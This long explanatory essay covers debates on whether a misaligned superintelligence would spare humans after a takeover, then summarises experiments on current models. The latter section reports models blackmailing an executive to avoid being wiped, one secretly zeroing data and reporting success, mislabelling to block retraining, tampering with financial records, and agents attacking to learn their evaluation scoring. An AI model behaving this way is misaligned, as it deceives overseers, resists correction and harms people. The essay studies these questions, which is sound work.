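Matolcsi finds 75 implausible, since a war over Taiwan or one researcher's illness could change the outcome. Greenblatt asked readers to suppose that Soares's work lowers the chance of a takeover by one in 10 billion. A small quantum event about 35 years ago could have determined whether somebody like Soares was born, so at least one in 10 billion of the branches since then should succeed, which is vastly more than $2^{-75}$. But each successful world would still have to pay ten universes, and Greenblatt agreed that such a low fraction would make trade difficult.

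Soares answered that he had chosen 75 as the point where the survivors can no longer trade for a star, not as an estimate of how many lucky changes a doomed Earth would need. His best guess was that it would need more than 75 if the changes began today. If they had begun 50 years ago, he thought 75 would very likely be enough, because different people would have been born.

Branches that split from ours earlier include more successes, but their inhabitants might care less about us. People who share our childhood memories might feel that they were rescuing themselves, whereas people whose history diverged from ours in 1880 would be rescuing strangers and would have many more lost worlds to choose from.

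### Insurance between civilisations

The payers could also be aliens who had worried about their own survival. Greenblatt imagines three planets, each with a 50 per cent chance of losing control to its AI. Their inhabitants agree in advance that any planet that keeps control will pay the AIs on the others to spare their makers. If the outcomes are independent, all three planets lose control only one time in eight, so each population's chance of survival rises from 50 to 87.5 per cent. Civilisations that can't communicate might reach the same arrangement acausally, if each reasons that it would have wanted the insurance before it knew how competent it was.

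Soares compares this to sharing a cancer insurance policy with a lifelong smoker who already has a grapefruit-sized tumour. A competent civilisation could think a little longer, discover that it was competent and decline to join. He adds that failures may be strongly correlated, because alignment could be too hard for every civilisation at our level.

Greenblatt answers that some would still succeed. Even if alignment turns out to be hard, he expects more than one in 1,000 of the civilisations that look about as competent as ours to keep control. In the table, one in 1,000 corresponds to a payment of a millionth, which they would have the resources to make. The objection that they might refuse to join is harder to answer, since a civilisation that already knows it has won gains nothing from the policy unless it thinks its decision affects what others do.

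### Which AI to pay

Soares also points out that the AI in one lost world may want paperclips while the AI in another wants giant gold obelisks. The survivors can't tell which is which. Matolcsi suggests that they choose which goals to serve at random, in proportion to how often misaligned AIs have them. If 1 per cent of lost worlds contain paperclip maximisers, those AIs bear 1 per cent of the losses from sparing humans and get 1 per cent of the payments, so they break even on the same terms as other AIs.

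Soares replied that the survivors could choose only among AIs that seemed plausible to them, and that most of these might not exist anywhere. If only one in 1,000 plausible goals belonged to a real AI, the survivors would waste nearly all the resources they offered and would need to offer a thousand times as much for the same deal. He thought the true factor could be much larger.

Matolcsi offered to bet $100 that independent judges would side with him, and Soares withdrew the argument while they were settling the terms. A successful civilisation could wait until evolved creatures in its own territory were about to build a misaligned AI, and use that AI as its sample. But Soares concluded that the scheme then amounts to a sale to local aliens, because the civilisation could introduce itself to the AI and trade it a star for the creatures that built it.

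### Whether the survivors would pay

People who controlled a universe might prefer to keep its resources for themselves. Soares guesses that one big universe would be more than twice as much fun as two small ones, so the survivors would rather spend their resources at home. Matolcsi accepts that anyone who values the total amount of happiness should refuse the trade, because it gives up more planets than it saves. He expects some people to want the trade anyway, and they could pay for it with their own property. If everyone alive today received an equal share of the universe, 80 people would own a hundred-millionth of it. Greenblatt likewise thinks it could be enough for a tiny fraction of those with power to spend a substantial part of their resources.

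The survivors would no longer be in danger, and Matolcsi worries that he would feel differently about paying after a million years of safety, so he wants to promise now that he will. One commenter compares this to a child who vows to spend all his adult money on comic books. Matolcsi thinks the adult might keep the promise if the child had asked for only one part in 100 million of the money.

Survivors who wanted to help might also have an option that takes fewer resources than paying the AI. They could simulate the lost world, move its people out of the simulation just before the AI kills them, and give them a home. Whether this would rescue the people who died or create new people who resemble them is a philosophical question, but survivors who saw no difference would have no reason to pay the AI to spare them.

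### Cooperation through correlated decisions

Evidential cooperation in large worlds assumes a universe large enough to contain many agents that reason much as the AI does but have different goals. When the AI decides to use a small share of its resources to further their goals, it gains evidence that they have made the same decision and are using a little of theirs to further its goals. The AI doesn't need to predict any particular partner, and the agents don't exchange messages or check who contributed.

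Let $c$ be what the AI gives up by being generous, and $B$ what it would gain if the others were generous too. Let $r$ be how much likelier their generosity is if the AI is generous than if it isn't. The AI should be generous if

$$rB > c.$$

If sparing humans takes a billionth of the AI's resources and the others' generosity would be worth ten billionths, doing so benefits the AI only if $r$ is above 0.1. It would be close to 1 for an exact copy of the AI, but could be almost zero for an agent with a different history and way of thinking.

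Even a generous AI might spend nothing on humans, because it would be trying to serve the goals of the other cooperating agents, and most of them may not care whether a species on Earth survives. Humans do have one advantage, because only the AI that took over Earth can spare them. Agents that want endangered civilisations to survive need help from the AIs that endanger them, whereas an agent that wants more obelisks can get them from anybody. This would give the AI some reason to spare humans if agents that care about endangered civilisations controlled a reasonable share of the resources in the wider universe.

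An AI that follows causal decision theory would ignore all this, because its choice has no effect on distant agents. AIs might drop that theory, since agents that can bind themselves to keep agreements often do better. Anthony DiGiovanni argues in a comment on *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that this benefit comes from changing what others expect of the agent, so it gives no reason to make sacrifices where nobody's expectations can change. He thinks selection would work against agents that make such sacrifices if these use up resources.

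Informed guesses about these mechanisms vary widely, and no data bear on them directly. A commenter under Matolcsi's essay gives a 15 per cent chance that humans survive through something like evidential cooperation, and a 30 per cent chance that an insurance trade saves them if nothing that takes fewer resources does. The sceptical commenter on Greenblatt's Redwood Research notes gives 1 per cent to trade with humans in other branches, and 5 to 10 per cent to trade with aliens of any kind.

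### Simulations that reward mercy

Matolcsi prefers to describe his proposal in terms of simulations, because an AI doesn't need an unusual decision theory to want to please someone who has power over it. If humans align an AI and settle much of the universe, he wants them to simulate many societies that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations must be good enough to fool a young AI that has just taken over.

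The simulators then watch what the AI does. It passes, and gets ten real planets, if it leaves people alone, stops anyone from building a dangerous rival, and changes its own code so that neither it nor its successors will harm humans for at least a billion years. If it harms people, or tries to find out whether its world is real before it changes its code, it gets at most a server to run on.

Let $q$ be the probability that a newly victorious AI gives to being in one of these simulations. By sparing humans, it loses one planet if its world is real and gains ten if it isn't. It should therefore spare them if

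$$10q > 1-q,$$

or $q > 1/11$. If it thinks the simulators are only 50 per cent likely to keep their word, $q$ has to be above 1/6.

One planet is too small a payment if sparing humans delays the AI. If the delay loses it a billionth of the reachable universe, that is at least a trillion stars, and an AI that wanted them all would turn down even ten planets. Matolcsi accepts this and suggests that people would readily offer a ten-millionth of their resources instead. For that payment, an AI that would lose a billionth by sparing humans should spare them if $q$ is above about 1 per cent.

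He would also reduce the ten-planet payment for each person killed, and would give only two planets if the AI killed everyone but ran their scans, which makes scans less tempting. If the payments keep that five-to-one ratio and the AI thinks there is a 50% chance it is in a simulation, it prefers to keep people alive once the full payment is above about 1.25 billionths of a universe.

The AI has to change its code early, because after it has spread across many galaxies, it will doubt that anyone would simulate so much and conclude that its world is real. If the change has lasted until then, the AI will still be unable to harm people on Earth. But a young AI may not know how to make the change permanent, since this is much the same problem that humans failed to solve when they built it.

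### Where the simulation argument could fail

Soares says the number of simulations makes no difference to an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible across all of reality. Such an AI values one simulated AI receiving ten million planets as much as a million receiving ten each. For this AI, the proposal is a trade between worlds, and the successful humans still have to give up $(1-p)/p$ billionths. Running more simulations can change the decision of an AI that considers only which kind of world it is probably in. Matolcsi includes the simulations because the first AI to take over might think that way.

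Soares regards the proposal as a threat to an AI that cares about its own experiences and counts each simulated copy. Such an AI would do better if nobody made the simulations, so he expects a sensible AI to ignore them. Matolcsi denies that it is a threat, because even an AI that fails the test gets a server and should be glad to exist.

A misaligned AI that had conquered its universe could also simulate young AIs and reward the ones that ignored humans. Matolcsi thinks humans would outbid it, because some of them would give many planets for one Earth, while a paperclip maximiser would never give up more planets than it got back. *Our Reality* proposes that a paperclip maximiser is running our world to collect a sample of the AIs that species like ours build. That simulator would have no obvious reason to reward AIs for sparing humans. An AI that thought many kinds of simulator were equally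 likely might disregard them all.

The AI might also calculate that humans almost never solve alignment, in which case few simulators would be human. Matolcsi suggests that simulators interfere with simulated AIs so that they underestimate humans' chances. A real AI that reached the same low estimate then couldn't trust it. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* describes hypothetical simulators who remove evidence of the outside world even from mathematics and logic. It isn't clear that anyone could do this to an AI and leave it able to reason well enough to take over a world.

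The AI might also ignore the simulation argument altogether. Matolcsi imagines it refusing to give up a planet it can see for the sake of simulators it has never met. He doubts that an AI with this attitude could take over, but admits that some very shrewd politicians would never take a simulation argument seriously.

Matolcsi acknowledges that even an AI that accepted the argument might kill billions of people during the takeover. To such an AI, the 0.05 gain in the earlier pathogen example is worth about 500,000 times as much as a ten-millionth of a universe.

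## Whether an AI would care about humans slightly

If an AI has nothing to gain by sparing humans, their survival depends on what it wants for its own sake. Leaving them a habitable Earth would probably take less than a billionth of a superintelligence's eventual resources, so it wouldn't have to care about them much to do so. Christiano thinks it may well care that much even if its developers fail to align it. Soares and Yudkowsky doubt this, and expect most kinds of slight interest in humans to do people little good.

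### Christiano's argument

Christiano made his case in 2023, in comments on an essay by Soares about whether AIs would come to share broad human values. He defines "kindness" narrowly as using some of one's resources to help whatever weak agents happen to exist get what they want. Wanting cows to get what cows want is kind in this sense, but liking to see cows in a field isn't. Soares calls this "pseudokindness" because he thinks the ordinary word has too many other associations.

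Christiano says people kill cows because it gets them something they value, and that they wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small gain. He thinks humanity would give well over a millionth of its resources to protecting what weak agents want. He puts world income at about $100 trillion a year, a millionth of which is $100 million.

Humans are also the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed. An AI that gave weak agents less than a trillionth of its resources would be a million times less kind than humans, and Christiano finds it strange to be confident that an AI would be so unkind. A single observation can justify a large change in belief. Someone might begin 99 per cent sure that only one intelligent species in a million is kind, and think there is a 1 per cent chance that half of all such species are. If the first species they examine is kind, they should become over 99.9 per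 cent sure that kindness is common.

Christiano also expects an AI's preferences to be a jumble, as human ones are, which gives many chances for at least one of them to be kind. Suppose an AI has a million preferences of equal weight, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of being kind. If those chances are independent, the AI will have ten kind preferences on average, and the chance that it has none is about 1 in 22,000. But if the preferences share one source and are either all kind or all unkind, the chance of any kindness is only 1 in 100,000. The argument therefore depends on the AI's preferences being varied as well as numerous.

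Competition would do little to remove such slight concern for humans, at least once the AIs' industry had outgrown Earth. Christiano concludes that whether an AI would have this concern depends mainly on the inductive biases of training, meaning its tendency to settle on some solutions over others that would work equally well.

### What a single species can show

Christiano thinks human kindness is fair evidence that AIs will be kind, even though humans are asking about a trait they have themselves. Any species that builds a powerful AI has reason to wonder whether the AI will kill it, so humans would have reason to ask the question even if they weren't kind. The same inference fails for love of art, because a species that loves art asks whether its AI will love art only because of its own tastes.

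Human kindness is fair evidence about intelligent species, but an AI comes from a different process. A selection effect might also remain. If only species whose members cooperate get as far as building AI, kindness could be common among those species but rare in the AIs they build. Christiano therefore also needs a reason to think training can produce kindness, as evolution did.

### Whether human kindness was an accident

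Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to a series of accidents. In Christiano's summary, early humans needed to trade favours but weren't clever enough to keep exact accounts of favours and kinship. The people near them were usually allies, so it paid to be nice to whoever was around. Humans also understand others partly by empathy, developed religions and came to believe in objective morality. Natural selection then had little time to remove kindness after people became clever enough to calculate when it was useful. Christiano takes Yudkowsky to conclude that aliens might have a 5 per cent chance of being kind and that AIs trained by machine learning have almost no chance.

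Christiano answers that a long list of causes makes kindness look less like a fluke. Whether it does depends on how the causes combine. Suppose there are ten causes, and a given species has an independent 50% chance of having each one. Fewer than one species in 1,000 would lack kindness if any one cause were enough, while fewer than one in 1,000 would have it if all ten were required. Christiano thinks the causes on Yudkowsky's list add together, and that other species would have their own lists.

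AIs might care slightly about humans because developers train them in settings where kindness to humans is a very useful strategy, and train them to imitate people known to be kind. Users then expect them to behave kindly. In his comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano says he could accept a probability as low as 50 per cent that an AI would care about humans, but not 10 per cent.

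When the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked Soares why the helpfulness of chatbots shouldn't give us hope, he compared AI training to human evolution. The usual form of this comparison is that people evolved a taste for sugar and fat because it helped them survive, and now satisfy it with ice cream. Similarly, an AI trained to please people may end up wanting something that was only correlated with pleasing them during training. Christiano objects that human kindness did persist when conditions changed, and that Yudkowsky gives no reason why a substitute would replace an AI's kindness when none replaced ours.

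Commenters on the exchange raised two further doubts. Human writing comes from saints and mass murderers, so an AI that learned to imitate people might resemble either. It might also imitate kind behaviour without having any preference for kindness. Experiments on language models provide some evidence on this, but only for AIs much weaker than a superintelligence.

Christiano finds one of the differences between humans and AIs persuasive. Evolution shaped human motives mostly while our ancestors were not very clever, whereas developers will keep training an AI after it becomes clever. He thinks this continued training would remove kindness only if kindness was a disadvantage in training. But he agrees that an AI trained long enough on tasks where kindness is a serious liability will stop being kind. Training an AI to win ruthless commercial or military contests might have this effect.

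Neither side has a theory that predicts which motives training will produce. This ignorance somewhat favours Christiano, because he needs only a substantial chance of kindness, while Yudkowsky puts that chance close to zero.

### Kindness that does people no good

Soares accepts that people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI devoted a trillionth of its resources to satisfying their preferences in precisely the right way. But he thinks most ways of satisfying a weak agent's preferences would end badly. For example, an AI that satisfied a baby's preferences might never let it grow up, and one that granted every wish might leave only the most careful people alive and well.

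The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives more examples. An AI might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might decide that all animals count nearly equally as people, and build a paradise for nematode worms because they are the most numerous. It might also copy everyone into a simulation and leave them alone, so that whoever first learned to control the simulation became dictator until the stars died. Yudkowsky and Soares use these examples to show how much the phrase "free people getting what they want" leaves open, not as predictions.

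Soares also doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might pay $5 to give all the world's fish what they want, but he would rather spend it helping them mature and learn the meaning of friendship. An AI might likewise spend a trillionth of its resources on something close to what humans want but better by its own standards, in which case existing people would get none of it.

Christiano thinks most people would behave better than this. If some creatures hated the help they proposed, they would try something else. He expects some utilitarians, who want to maximise total welfare, to be an exception. But he thinks an AI could avoid killing people by respecting their autonomy, without working out what they would want if they were wiser.

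How well this works depends on what the weaker species is like. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer argues that people would find it hard to give a superintelligence sensible instructions even if it wanted to follow them. Ants cannot comment on our plans for them. Christiano instead uses the comparison of a species that can communicate clearly and has preferences about as coherent as ours, so it could at least object to being killed.

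Soares replied that people might agree to every step of a process and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start, just as a teenager might bind himself for life to a foolish philosophy if he could. That is a serious worry about what would happen to people, but it doesn't show that the AI would kill them.

Another participant, Vladimir Nesov, suggested that an AI could care for humans without a theory of what they want. It could treat humans and their surroundings as a closed system, give that system some resources and leave it alone. This would avoid most of the misunderstandings Soares describes, but people could still destroy themselves. The AI would also probably interfere at least enough to stop them from building a rival.

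By the end, Soares had moved somewhat towards expecting an AI to keep people and warp them in a direction it preferred, instead of killing them. He thought Christiano's argument could support at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of this. He still doubted that AIs would commonly care about doing right by people in a sensible way. Greenblatt's definition of extinction treats drastically changing people against their will as killing them, so under that definition Soares's shift is a smaller concession.

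Christiano agrees that people might survive only as stored copies of their brains if an AI devoted a trillionth of its resources to kindness. If it devoted a billionth, he doesn't think anybody would have to die.

### Whether kindness survives reflection

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thinks an AI could start out kind and stop caring about existing people once it understood the world better. Someone from an earlier age might be shocked that we do nothing for the gods in the sky, but we don't feel cruel, because we no longer think the idea of gods describes anything. Habryka expects that an AI refining its concepts would likewise drop ideas such as "agent" and "preference". It might then care about an idealised version of a human that few of us would recognise.

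He expects the same of himself. After enough thought, he would probably give beings who happened to be alive in 2022 no more weight than others who could exist instead. Christiano replied that this is mainly a prediction about what humans would want after long reflection, and that he doesn't believe they would collectively abandon 99 per cent of their kindness to existing creatures. Greenblatt also finds the prediction implausible. He might agree to end copies of himself if the resources had a better use, but he expects he would still want to keep people alive if they wished to live.

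Nobody has reflected long enough to test either prediction. Greenblatt adds that people may make binding promises before they finish reflecting, so that their early values continue to affect what they do. An AI might do the same, particularly if it wanted to protect its current goals from later changes of mind.

### The fragility of value

Many of these objections draw on the idea that value is fragile. *Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith, 2024) defines this as the claim that slightly different value systems tend to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation.

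For example, suppose an AI divides 100 units of resources between people's comfort and their freedom, and people score their lives as the square root of the two amounts multiplied together. People would choose 50 of each, for a score of 50. An AI that maximised a similar product but gave comfort nine times as much weight would choose 90 and 10, and their score would be 30. An AI that cared only about comfort would choose 100 and 0, and their score would be 0.

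Moderate errors in the weights therefore lose part of the value, but leaving out one essential ingredient can lose all of it. The supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies makes the same distinction. If an AI had all human values at a low weight, they would still matter once it had satisfied its larger goals. An AI with only some of them, such as a drive resembling conservationism, might instead preserve a version of humanity that it had edited to suit itself, just as human conservationists might edit out mosquitoes that kill children.

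Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI could in principle have the goal of doing what people mean, so developers wouldn't have to list every human value. But they consider giving an AI this goal unrealistic with present training methods, which shape an AI's goals only coarsely and indirectly.

Fragility is a stronger objection to hopes for an excellent future than to hopes for survival. An AI that wanted people to stay alive could get nearly everything else about their lives wrong and still not kill them. The objection does apply to survival if the AI cares about something that only tends to accompany living people, such as smiling faces or expressions of thanks.

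Carlsmith replied to the book in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025). He points out that image-recognition systems classify pictures differently from people, and that some altered images fool them but wouldn't fool a person, yet they can be reliable enough for practical use, even on pictures unlike those in their training. An AI with alien motives might be reliably safe in the same way. But Carlsmith also says it would be extremely dangerous to depend on such an AI to turn down chances to seize power. An AI that has taken over has already failed to turn down such a chance, although it might still refuse to kill.

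### From a slight preference to a share of resources

Even the right preference doesn't guarantee humans any resources. Let $w$ be its weight, $R_H$ what the AI gives humans and $R_A$ what it keeps for its other goals. If the AI maximises

$$w\ln R_H + (1-w)\ln R_A,$$

it gives humans exactly a share $w$ of what it has. If it maximises $wR_H + (1-w)R_A$ instead, it gives them nothing whenever $w$ is below one half. In the logarithmic formula, each extra unit is worth less the more a goal already has, so even a minor goal gets something. In the linear one, the larger goal takes everything. Christiano's inference from a trace of kindness to a trace of resources works for an AI of the logarithmic kind, or for one whose competing preferences each get a budget.

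An AI can also lose a preference as it turns its goals into plans. One commenter argues that accounting for humans complicates every calculation. If the AI can treat the Earth as raw material, it has fewer variables to track and can take more shortcuts, from the design of its hardware upwards. The computing power it saves might be worth more to it than the sunlight it would otherwise leave us. The commenter adds that humans complicate its plans most at the beginning, when they still make up much of the AI's world.

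This is less convincing if the AI leaves humans alone. A rule to stay out of a region is easy to follow, and engineers who route a road around a nature reserve don't need to model every bird in it. But no such boundary would exist in the early years, because people and industry would be using the same planet.

The preference would also have to survive each time the AI redesigned itself. If each of 50 redesigns had a 5 per cent chance of removing the preference, it would survive them all only about 8 per cent of the time. An AI that wants to keep its goals would try to copy even the minor ones accurately. If that cut the chance of loss to 0.1 per cent per redesign, the preference would survive about 95 per cent of the time. But early AIs might not know all of their own preferences, and they couldn't deliberately protect the ones they didn't know about.

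### Preferences worse than indifference

Christiano left spite out of his argument for kindness, but in his comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* he mentions that AIs may simply not like humans very much. A jumble of preferences could produce hostility as easily as kindness. In the earlier example of an AI with a million preferences, if each is as likely to be hostile as kind, the AI will have about ten of each on average, and the hostile ones will outnumber the kind ones in slightly under half of cases. If it averages 15 kind preferences and 5 hostile ones, the kind ones will outnumber the hostile ones about 99 per cent of the time.

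So Christiano's argument depends on training favouring kindness over hostility. The supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies argues that an AI that picked up preferences from whatever people write about would care about Hell about as much as Heaven, unless something biased it towards what people like. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly don't expect AIs to pick up preferences this way. They suspect that doing so is a human quirk, possibly related to peer pressure and our tribal ancestry. If AIs do pick up preferences this way, rewarding them for being helpful and harmless would supply some of the bias, but it might also teach them only to appear kind.

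An AI could also treat people terribly without disliking them. Suppose training left it wanting humans who approve of it. Existing people are hard to please, so it might alter their brains or replace them with people who approved of everything. As one commenter notes, many people love dogs and would still like to make them more obedient or prettier.

Another commenter points out that humans use far more resources to produce meat, milk and eggs than to protect animals. Farm animals might be better off if people had no interest in them. Christiano can answer that people farm animals for their products, while a superintelligence could make almost anything it wanted without humans, but that answer fails if the superintelligence wants humans themselves.

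An indifferent AI would probably kill people quickly, but one that wanted altered or suffering humans might keep them that way for as long as it had energy.

### Whether intelligence leads to morality

Even if training didn't make an AI care about humans, it might come to care by working out that killing them is wrong. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* argues that an AI able to reason generally would discover moral truths just as it would discover that evolution happened. Although we can imagine a brilliant agent that only makes paperclips, the essay argues that an agent 100,000 times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would probably see that some things aren't worth doing.

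The essay quotes Bostrom's answer that an agent can be motivated to do anything if it has standing desires strong enough to override its other motives. Stuart Armstrong goes further in *General purpose intelligence*, arguing that if humans can build a human-level AI, they can build one with any goal, and that the same holds for any superintelligence they could build.

One reason to believe that a superintelligence could be indifferent to morality is that predicting which action would make the most paperclips is a factual problem. A superintelligence that knew every moral truth could still solve it, and somebody could build a machine that always took the action the superintelligence identified. That machine would be as capable as the superintelligence and wouldn't care what was right.

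But showing that people could build such a machine doesn't show that they will. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that writers on AI risk treat the orthogonality thesis as if it meant that intelligence and goals are almost unrelated. The criticism is fair and leaves open some chance that greater understanding would make an AI kinder.

Moral truth would also have to favour keeping humans alive. If the right thing to do were to create as much happiness as possible, an AI that learned this might replace us with beings who could be happier on the same resources. Some people think it would be best for a smarter species to replace humans. Yudkowsky and Soares, who describe their own values as broad and cosmopolitan, reject that view because they expect AIs to bring about a future that is bad for everyone.

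Most moral views forbid killing billions of people to increase one's resources by a billionth. An AI that cared at all about moral truth would therefore probably spare humans, unless the true morality strictly required maximising something.

### Curiosity

People sometimes hope that a superintelligence would keep humans out of curiosity. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another part of the supplement, that an AI can seek information without enjoying it. It can estimate the value of information, meaning how much better it expects to do with the information than without it. An AI could investigate a strange noise because its records showed that such noises often turn out to matter, without feeling the curiosity that leads humans to investigate.

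They don't expect such an AI to give itself human curiosity for the pleasure it would bring. Their example is an AI that wants only to fill the universe with titanium cubes. It could predict that a version of itself capable of happiness would be glad of the change, but also that this version would use some resources on being happy and make fewer cubes, so it would refuse. A person would similarly refuse a pill that would make them obsessed with titanium cubes, even knowing that they would be glad afterwards to have taken it.

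The value of information could still give an AI a reason to spare humans. If it saw a 1 per cent chance that living humans would teach it something that improved all its later results by a millionth, keeping them would be worth a hundred-millionth of everything it could achieve, ten times what it would lose by giving up a billionth. *Epistle to the Successor*, an appeal addressed to a future AI, similarly argues that the AI will know much more later, and that recreating the biosphere then might use more resources than preserving it now.

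But detailed scans and samples might preserve nearly all of that information with far fewer resources. The AI's interest would also fade as it learned. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake. It might use a whole galaxy to try every plausible recipe, then turn the remaining billion galaxies into the best cheesecake it found and never try anything new again.

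An AI might instead value interesting things for their own sake. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in a passage quoted in Huntington's (2026) review, grants that a machine could marvel at the universe if people carefully crafted it to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* that even such an AI could almost certainly use our matter and energy to make something it found more interesting than humans.

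An AI might find other things more interesting than humans, but that is decisive only if it puts all its resources into the single most interesting thing. A museum that acquires a better painting doesn't throw out the rest. An AI that valued variety might easily give a billionth of its resources to the only civilisation it knew of that had built a superintelligence.

An AI that cared slightly about humans could show it in ways that few people would welcome. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI interested in its own history might preserve human brains or keep a digital record of them, and perhaps occasionally run copies under controlled conditions. If it preferred living people, it could find them more interesting in a war or a famine than in peace.

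## What experiments on current models show

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about which motives training gives an AI. Nobody can yet test this on a superintelligence, but researchers can deliberately train existing language models badly, or put them in tempting situations, and see how they treat people. A misaligned model might still refrain from hurting people, as Christiano hopes. It might hurt them only when that serves another goal, as Soares expects, or it might be hostile to them.

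### Hostility from narrow training

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. Afterwards, on questions unrelated to code, the model sometimes expressed a willingness to kill humans and a wish to take over the world. The team called this emergent misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as teaching material, didn't have this effect. The model seems to have learned something about the intentions behind the code.

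The original study found misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time on eight questions that the team had picked afterwards because the results were interesting. On 48 questions registered in advance, the rate was 6 per cent. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) make this criticism in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. (This is Ariel Goldstein, not the Goldstein who wrote about war.) In a much larger replication, they trained GPT-4o and 12 models with publicly available weights on insecure code, trained copies on secure code, and had both versions complete 240 neutrally worded sentences.

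The effect reappeared in GPT-4o. Of the other 12 models, only two showed it in both training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. One of them was DeepSeek-V3.1. When asked what it would do to someone who betrayed its trust, the copy trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code wrote that it would track the person down with a gun and make them beg for their life before shooting them.

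In the runs where the effect appeared, models had learned 93 per cent of the coding task on average before it set in, so developers could often avoid it by stopping early. But larger models were more susceptible, and alignment fell further in models that started out better aligned. Schreiber and Goldstein caution that the second pattern might reflect a general sensitivity to extra training.

Other kinds of data can do the same. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that the rate of misaligned answers from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B rose from zero to about 41 per cent after training on risky financial data. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite an experiment closer to how an AI might go wrong by accident, in which models became broadly misaligned after learning to cheat for higher scores, although the training data contained nothing harmful.

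*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) attributes the effect to a persona the model already had before the narrow training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report related evidence. They could partly predict how well a model would answer particular questions after the narrow training by looking at its internal activity beforehand.

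These results complicate both sides' arguments. An indifferent AI would have no reason to make anyone beg, so the models don't fit Soares's description. They do fit Christiano's view that AIs acquire a mix of human motives, but here a small amount of training brought out cruelty. An AI that acted on such motives would be worse for people than an indifferent one. However, the evidence is what models wrote, and even in GPT-4o most answers weren't misaligned.

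### Goals set against people

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested how models behave as agents with tools and a goal. In one fictional scenario, a model meant to serve American interests reads in company emails that a man is about to have it wiped and that he is having an affair. The model can use the affair to blackmail him into stopping the wipe. In another scenario, a model's goals conflict with keeping a person alive. Models from several companies took harmful actions in these tests, including the lethal action in the second scenario.

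The written reasoning in the blackmail test doesn't suggest hatred. One model called blackmail an "ethical gray area" but went ahead because it couldn't serve American interests once it was wiped. Its reasoning included an objection to harming Kyle but gave it too little weight.

Anthropic's scenario put the model's whole goal at stake, so how much the model cared about humans mattered. This resembles the takeover example in which an AI can improve its chance of victory by releasing a pathogen. In Christiano's case, by contrast, a secure AI would give up only perhaps a billionth of its resources to spare humans. A model that failed Anthropic's test could still care enough to do that.

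Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96 per cent of the time, but that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in the same evaluation. In a technical post with the same title, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) say they think that when the older models had to act on their own, they fell back on what they had learned from science fiction about how AIs behave, because their safety training consisted mostly of conversations. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

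Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resisted similar temptations reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the transcripts also included careful ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Training on conversations in which the model advised users about their own ethical dilemmas worked at least as well, with far less text. That result supports Christiano's view, because it shows that training in one setting can improve how a model treats people in a very different one.

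### Concern for others in the newest agents

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for new failures in models from six companies. In one scenario, an AI company plans to remove a model's internal representations of introspection, and the agent running the experiment has already objected that this would stop the model from withdrawing its consent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs. In 11 of those it acted secretly, for example by replacing the data for the procedure with zeros and reporting success. Most other models also interfered in some runs, but they nearly always told the team.

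Claude models lied for similar reasons when judging whether another AI had followed instructions involving mass surveillance or experiments meant to distress AIs. The other AI had always refused. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74 per cent of the time when the researchers said that the correct label would be used to train such refusals away, and 3 per cent of the time when they said that the wrong label would be used to do so.

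So these models act on something that works like moral concern, but they don't reserve it for humans, and it can lead them to deceive the people in charge. An AI with such motives might disempower humans for reasons it thought were good, but it would be much less likely to kill them than one with the spoiled DeepSeek model's motives.

The concern is also unreliable. In another scenario, a company founder wants to hide a $35,000 payment to himself from his investors. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. In another run, GPT-5.5 instead leaked the evidence to the company's lawyer and warned the investors against the founder's wishes. Lynch and colleagues looked for scenarios that produced failures and adjusted them to particular models, so their figures don't show how often models would do these things in ordinary use.

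The attack on Hugging Face looks more like indifference than ill will. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents seemed to be motivated mainly by a wish to understand how their evaluation was scored.

### What models say lives are worth

If a model had a stable set of values, researchers could try to measure the weight it gives to human lives. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, presented 23 language models with pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes and made them choose between the two. From the choices, they estimated a value for each outcome. Their method treats the value of outcome $x$ as varying around an average $\mu_x$ with variance $\sigma_x^2$, so that the model prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability

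$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model picks the better outcome about 84 per cent of the time. Larger models' choices fitted this pattern better and went round in circles less often.

To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number $N$ of people in each group $X$ and fitted the curve

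$$U_X(N) = a_X\ln N + b_X.$$

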